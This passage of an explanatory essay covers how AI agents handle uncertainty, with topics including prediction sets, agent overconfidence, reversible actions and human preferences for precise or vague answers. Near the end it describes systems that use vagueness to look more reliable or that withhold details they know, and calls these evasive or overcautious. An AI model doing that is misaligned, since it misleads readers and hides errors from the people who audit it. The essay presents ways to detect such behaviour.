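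The disadvantage is that longer tasks need a lower confidence threshold, because the lowest of many confidences tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. A lower threshold lets more options into each set, so the robot asks more questions. Longer tasks also give it more chances to ask. If the food-sorting robot had independently had a 58 percent chance of asking at each of three steps, it would have asked at least once in about 93 percent of trials, close to the 92 percent that Ren and colleagues observed. SafeCommit has no such guarantee for whole tasks. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the agent's actions, but leave a better solution to future work.

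### Do agents know when they are failing?

All these methods need a signal that something is wrong while there is still time to act. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that they would complete the task, and compared the average forecast with the actual success rate. The tasks were questions that require a few searches and household tasks of up to 50 steps. A positive number means that the agent was overconfident:

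| Agent and task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household | +30 points | +83 points |

Overconfidence grew in every case, though the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts. In the household tasks, successful runs tended to finish early, so most runs still going near step 50 were about to fail. The agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. The two Qwen agents' errors partly cancel out when averaged over the whole run. A rule that stops an agent when its forecast falls below a fixed level could stop it too soon at the beginning of a run and let it continue too long near the end.

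The step number was often a better warning of failure than the agent's own forecast. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step number ranked a successful run above a failing one 76 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the agent's forecast. Llama's forecast did so 29 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. On the search questions, however, Gemini's forecasts were more informative than the step number. Confidence in single actions was no better at warning of failure. At the first error in a household run, Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence in its action averaged 86 percent.

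Agreement between repeated runs seems to be a better signal for some models. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 search questions. When agents answered only if three runs agreed, three of the models answered 54 to 62 percent of the questions and got 87 to 88 percent of those right, compared with 74 to 82 percent in single runs. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

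As with a single model's repeated answers, checking for agreement does not catch errors repeated across runs, which made up 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistakes. Three runs also cost three times as much as one. The method suits tasks that don't change anything outside the agent, such as searching a fixed collection of documents. An agent cannot repeat an action like sending an email just to check for agreement, but it could compare three plans before sending anything.

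### Doubts lost between steps

An agent may not carry its uncertainty from one step of a plan to the next. Suppose it concludes with 60 percent confidence that a folder is disposable, but passes on only "the folder is disposable" to the next step. There, it is 95 percent sure that deleting the folder is right if that statement is true. Deletion appears to be 95 percent safe, but the chance that both judgements are right is only 57 percent.

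In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pass the alternatives to the next stage as well. Their method keeps a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed record of the model's internal activity, and adjusts the weights when new evidence arrives. They tested it with two small models on four question sets. One stage saw private evidence, and the next received that stage's result along with new public evidence.

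LProp gave the best answers in all eight combinations and ranked right answers above wrong ones most reliably. On yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, with Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.83, while the best of four other methods scored 0.79. Further tests suggested that the record of internal activity helped the model correct errors better than the probabilities alone could. But the tests covered question answering, where a later step can still revise the answer, while new evidence that arrives after an agent has deleted something is too late to prevent the deletion.

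A coarser answer, such as "the folder is either disposable or shared", is a simpler way to convey doubt, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal activity.

### When caution does harm

Asking, checking and waiting all take time, and a person who has to answer at most of the steps may get little benefit from the agent. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes the person is always right. The food-sorting robot asks for help at 58 percent of steps, or about 1.7 times in a three-step trial. If 5 percent of the answers were wrong, about 8 or 9 percent of trials would include a wrong answer.

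Stopping can be harmful. Suppose an agent that is moving a patient's hospital appointment cancels the old one and then becomes unsure which new one to book. If it stops now, the patient has no appointment, whereas stopping before the cancellation would have kept the old one. The agent should therefore put a fallback through the same test as any other action, and do so before taking the first step it can't undo. SafeCommit's simulator records a fallback as an uncompleted task but never as harmful.

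For this reason, Lin and colleagues distinguish the risk of failure from the benefit of intervening. Two runs may each have a 40 percent risk of failing, but a question helps only if the answer can still change the result. If one agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket and another has just bought one, only the first gains much from asking about the date.

### Reversible actions

If a mistake is easy to undo, trying an action can be better than checking it first. Suppose an action has an 80 percent chance of being right and is worth 1 if it is, while a perfectly reliable check subtracts 0.1. If the agent checks first and acts only when the action is right, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the agent acts at once and loses 0.25 by undoing a mistake, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is slightly better. If the mistake is permanent and subtracts 20, the expected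 value of acting at once is 0.8 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2.

Some robot planners choose low-level details arbitrarily, on the assumption that the robot can undo a bad choice. SafeCommit lets an agent prepare a reversible change and inspect its effects before making it final, but requires a full safety test before irreversible actions such as sending a message or revealing a secret. Developers can also block whole classes of irreversible actions in advance. Lin and colleagues suggest that these limits may prevent the worst harm even when the agent's confidence in particular actions is unreliable.

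A reversible action may be the nearest thing an agent has to a coarser answer. Moving a folder it is unsure about to a holding area leaves open both deleting it and keeping it, much as "dog" leaves open several breeds. Unlike the answer "dog", though, the move can still be wrong, because any program that needs the folder in the meantime will fail, and restoring the folder may not repair the damage.

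Undoing a mistake does not guarantee success. In Lin and colleagues' household runs where the agent based on Qwen3.5-9B made an error, it got back to where it had been before its first error 60 percent of the time but completed the task only 10 percent of the time. Some of these tasks were probably harder to begin with, and every detour used up part of the 50-step limit.

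## How do people choose and receive coarser answers?

DARTS gives no reward for a wrong answer, however narrow, but people who receive an answer often prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked participants to rank estimates by preference. One question concerned the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. After learning that the true number was 159, 90 percent of participants preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300".

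Yaniv and Foster proposed a formula for such preferences, in which a lower score is better:

L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The first term is the error relative to the precision claimed, and the second penalizes width. *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison* (Isengildina and Mattos, 2015) gives the original value of α as 0.74. With this value, the narrow estimate scores 14/10 + 0.74 × 2.30 = 3.1, and the wide one scores 16/250 + 0.74 × 5.52 = 4.1.

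Preferring the narrow range makes some sense. Its midpoint is off by 14 countries and the wide range's is off by 16, so the narrow range is slightly better for anyone who needs a single number. But someone who buys one flag per member and relies on the narrow range's upper limit of 150 will be nine flags short.

Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students what they would pay for forecasts of a share price, starting from a $30 forecast. The students would pay about $4 more if the forecast range contained the final price, and about $2.50 less for each extra dollar of width.

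### Ranges that are too narrow

People also give ranges that are too narrow. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people 42 general-knowledge questions and told them to give ranges that would contain the truth 95 percent of the time. Only 43 percent of the ranges did. To reach 95 percent, a typical participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. Widened that much, an estimate of 200–260 million for the population of the United States would run from below zero to 740 million.

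Overconfidence is one explanation for narrow ranges. Yaniv and Foster suggest another, that people avoid ranges too wide to be useful. A listener notices at once that an answer is vague, but may not learn until much later, if ever, that it was wrong. People told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation gave ranges about as wide as those from people told to be 95 percent sure.

People still gave wider ranges when they knew less, and the correlation between width and error was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on how the researchers asked. A person's range is therefore a better guide to how far off they are likely to be than to the limits on the true value.

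People also tend to prefer narrow answers when they predict categories. Yaniv and Foster cite experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter from 1993, in which people read a description of someone and predicted a category for that person. They often chose a narrow category, such as the physics department, over a broader one that included it, such as the natural sciences. In one experiment they did so even though the broader category had the higher expected payoff.

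### Choosing the precision of a memory

In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) studied how people decide when to retreat to a coarser answer. Forty students answered 40 questions twice, once with a narrow range and once with a wide one, such as a 3-year and then a 10-year range for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title. They then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

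The students chose the narrow answer 41 percent of the time. Of all the narrow answers, 32 percent were right, compared with 75 percent of the wide ones and 59 percent of the ones the students chose. Their choices were far from random, since the narrow answer was right for 50 percent of the questions where they kept it and 21 percent of those where they retreated. But if they had retreated equally often at random, about 57 percent of their answers would have been right, so most of the gain over always giving the narrow answer came from retreating at all. Choosing when to retreat mainly made the narrow answers they kept more reliable.

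In a second experiment, 32 students also gave their confidence in each answer. Their confidence averaged 45 percent for narrow answers, of which 28 percent were right, and 71 percent for wide answers, of which 65 percent were right. The language models that predicted ages at death were likewise most overconfident about their most precise answers.

Goldsmith and colleagues compared two explanations of how people choose the precision of their answers. People might give the most precise answer that passes a confidence threshold, much as Climbing does, or they might weigh the expected value of each answer. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) reports that the threshold rule accounted for about 90 percent of choices and the expected-value rule for 76 percent. People did respond to stated stakes, lowering their threshold when the payoffs favoured precision.

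### When no answer is both safe and useful

A person who knows almost nothing about a subject can meet a confidence threshold only by giving an absurdly wide answer, such as that *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* came out "sometime between 1880 and 1970". Ackerman and Goldsmith tested whether people would give such answers by letting 24 students choose any range they liked for 20 moderately difficult questions and 20 very difficult ones. The students could have made all their answers equally safe by widening the ranges, but they got 63 percent of the easier questions right and only 37 percent of the harder ones. They were also less confident about their answers to the harder questions, so they knowingly gave riskier answers.

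Ackerman and Goldsmith conclude that people also have a minimum standard of informativeness, and often lower their confidence threshold to meet it. Another group, who were allowed to say "I don't know", did so for 45 percent of the harder questions and 30 percent of the easier ones. Because they were still overconfident, only 39 percent of the answers they did give to the harder questions were right.

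How precise an answer must be depends on the question and the audience. Israeli judges accepted a 30-year range for Franklin Roosevelt's first election as US president, but not for the year David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, moved to what is now Israel. The cost formula used earlier values even a trivial answer above silence if the answer is certain to be correct, but people often prefer "I don't know".

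### What a vague answer implies

Ackerman and Goldsmith relate these two standards to maxims of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. The maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the situation requires, but no more. The maxim of quality is to say only what one believes to be true and has evidence for.

Together, the maxims let a listener infer from a vague answer that the speaker may not know the precise one. Suppose a traveller asks when the last train leaves and a local answers "some time after ten". The traveller obviously needs the exact time, and a cooperative speaker who knew it would have given it, so the traveller concludes that the local doesn't know. If the traveller had asked only whether there was time for dinner, the same answer would not suggest ignorance, because it would have been precise enough.

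This inference can go wrong when a machine gives the answer. In the birth-date example, a system with an error penalty of 5 gives only the decade, although it assigns 90 percent probability to a particular year. A reader may wrongly conclude that the system has no information about the year. A system that gives only the year for every date is misleading in a similar way, because it does so regardless of its confidence in the full date.

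### Highlighting, removing or blurring

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested how readers respond when doubtful details disappear from a machine's answer. They gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had already marked 43 percent of the claims as false. Each participant read four biographies in one of five versions. In the vague version, for instance, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants also judged whether a statement about each subject was true, and could check it on Wikipedia. The average results were:

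| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Perceived completeness (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 | 78% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 66% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 78% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 | 86% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 | 90% |

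Readers trusted the text more and thought it more correct when its false parts were either removed or made vague than they did with the other three versions. Do and Geyer found no significant differences in how complete, relevant, concise or coherent the texts seemed. But with about 30 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate loss in these qualities, and the text with removals scored lowest for completeness. The biographies were also of obscure people, so readers were unlikely to notice what was missing.

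For judging statements, both edited versions were significantly better than the version with false parts highlighted, but not significantly better than any other. The study does not show that making claims vague is better than removing them. It does provide evidence from people, which the tests of Selective Abstraction lacked because they used AI judges to compare the texts.

### Was the trust deserved?

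In this experiment, readers had good reason to trust the edited texts, because human fact-checkers had found the errors and the researchers had corrected the vague wording by hand. An automatic checker would miss some errors. The original biographies had about 34 claims each, 15 of them false. If a checker caught 80 percent of the false claims and flagged no true ones, the reader would see a clean text in which 3 of the 22 unchanged specific claims, about one in seven, were false.

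Highlighting would miss the same three claims, but the reader would see twelve others marked as false and might doubt the rest. Making those twelve vague removes this warning. It also hides how unreliable the underlying model is, which matters if the reader later uses that model without the checker. Readers of the vague version gave the lowest average rating for understanding when the system might be wrong (2.97 out of 5, against 3.69 for those who saw the false parts highlighted), but the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

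Telling readers about the editing may not reduce their trust. The version with removals marked each one with "[..]", while the vague version had no marks, and readers trusted both equally. This is only indirect evidence, because the versions also differed in content. A better test would compare identical vague texts with and without a notice.

### People and prediction sets

People sometimes express doubt by listing several possible answers instead of widening a range. *Regulation of Memory Accuracy with Multiple Answers* (Luna, Higham and Martin-Luengo, 2011) calls this the "plurality option" and describes it as closely related to choosing a level of precision. A machine does the equivalent when it outputs a prediction set.

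*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people use prediction sets. Straitouri and Rodriguez found in 2023 that people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from within the set. But under this restriction, nobody can choose the right label if the set omits it. Suppose an expert is right 80 percent of the time without help, and the sets contain the right label 95 percent of the time. To do better with the sets, the expert must choose correctly from more than 84 percent of those that contain the right label.

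People who are free to ignore the set use it in different ways. In a 2024 image-labelling experiment by Zhang and others (not the Zhang of *Conformal Structured Prediction*), some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others read the set first and considered only the labels in it. Some may also have considered similar labels outside the set, treating it as a coarser answer, as if "golden retriever or Labrador" meant "some kind of retriever". Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues in 2022 described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

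Hullman and colleagues argue that there is no single best way to act on a prediction set, because the set doesn't show which of its members is more likely. In their example, the conditions A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95 percent prediction set contains B and C. One decision-maker divides 95 percent between B and C in proportion to their priors, which gives C a probability of 32 percent. Another treats B and C as equally likely, which gives C 50 percent. If a treatment for C is worthwhile only when C's probability is above 40 percent, only the second decision-maker will give it.

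Even the first calculation is flawed, since the 95 percent is an average over all cases and may not apply to this set. Someone with records of many earlier sets and their true answers could learn how often C was right when the set was {B, C}, but few users have such records. The max-min rule of Kiyani and colleagues uses no probabilities, but it suits only people who want to protect themselves against the worst outcome in the set.

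Calibrated probabilities are easier to act on, but they can also mislead if the person has information the model lacks. A doctor who has examined a patient may have good reason to depart from a probability based only on a photograph. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend testing which strategies people use, and warn against drawing general conclusions about the best coverage level from a single experiment.

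### Vagueness as concealment

Vagueness can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Do and Geyer cite research finding that deliberate vagueness helps people preserve their credibility. Wikipedia advises its editors against vague claims, which it calls "weasel words". Vague claims are also harder to check. A reader can look up whether an architect moved to Paris in 1950, and a developer can count an error if the claim is wrong. If the system says only that the architect moved to "another country in the 1950s", the claim would be true of so many different moves that few people would try to refute it.

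Measuring accuracy alone can hide a decline, even when nobody intends to deceive. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Fisher in which people recalled a filmed robbery soon after watching it and again 40 days later. They made the same number of statements each time, and about 90 percent were right, but independent judges rated the later statements as coarser. Reporting specificity along with accuracy would show this loss.

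But specificity scores do not show whether the vagueness was necessary. A system that knows the exact day but gives only the year gets the same score as one that knows only the year. Goldsmith and colleagues could distinguish these cases because their participants had to give a narrow answer even when they later chose the wide one. Only 21 percent of the narrow answers participants held back were right, so most of the retreats were justified. An auditor could make the same check on a machine by recording its specific answer before coarsening. If 90 percent of the withheld details were right, the system would be either far too cautious or evasive.

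Readers also need to know when a system has withheld detail and why, because otherwise they tend to assume the system doesn't know. "1870s (year uncertain)" and "1870s (exact date withheld for privacy)" justify different conclusions. When Do and Geyer asked six people how to mark removed text, most preferred "[..]" to "[text removed due to uncertainty]" because they wanted fewer distractions, although the shorter mark gives no reason for the removal.

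Do and Geyer suggest letting readers reveal the hidden text by moving the mouse over the answer. This would make the system easier to check, but it would also show readers the doubtful details again. In their experiment, people who were shown highlighted false claims accepted false statements significantly more often than people who read the vague version. A reader who likes precise answers may copy a hidden date and ignore the warning.
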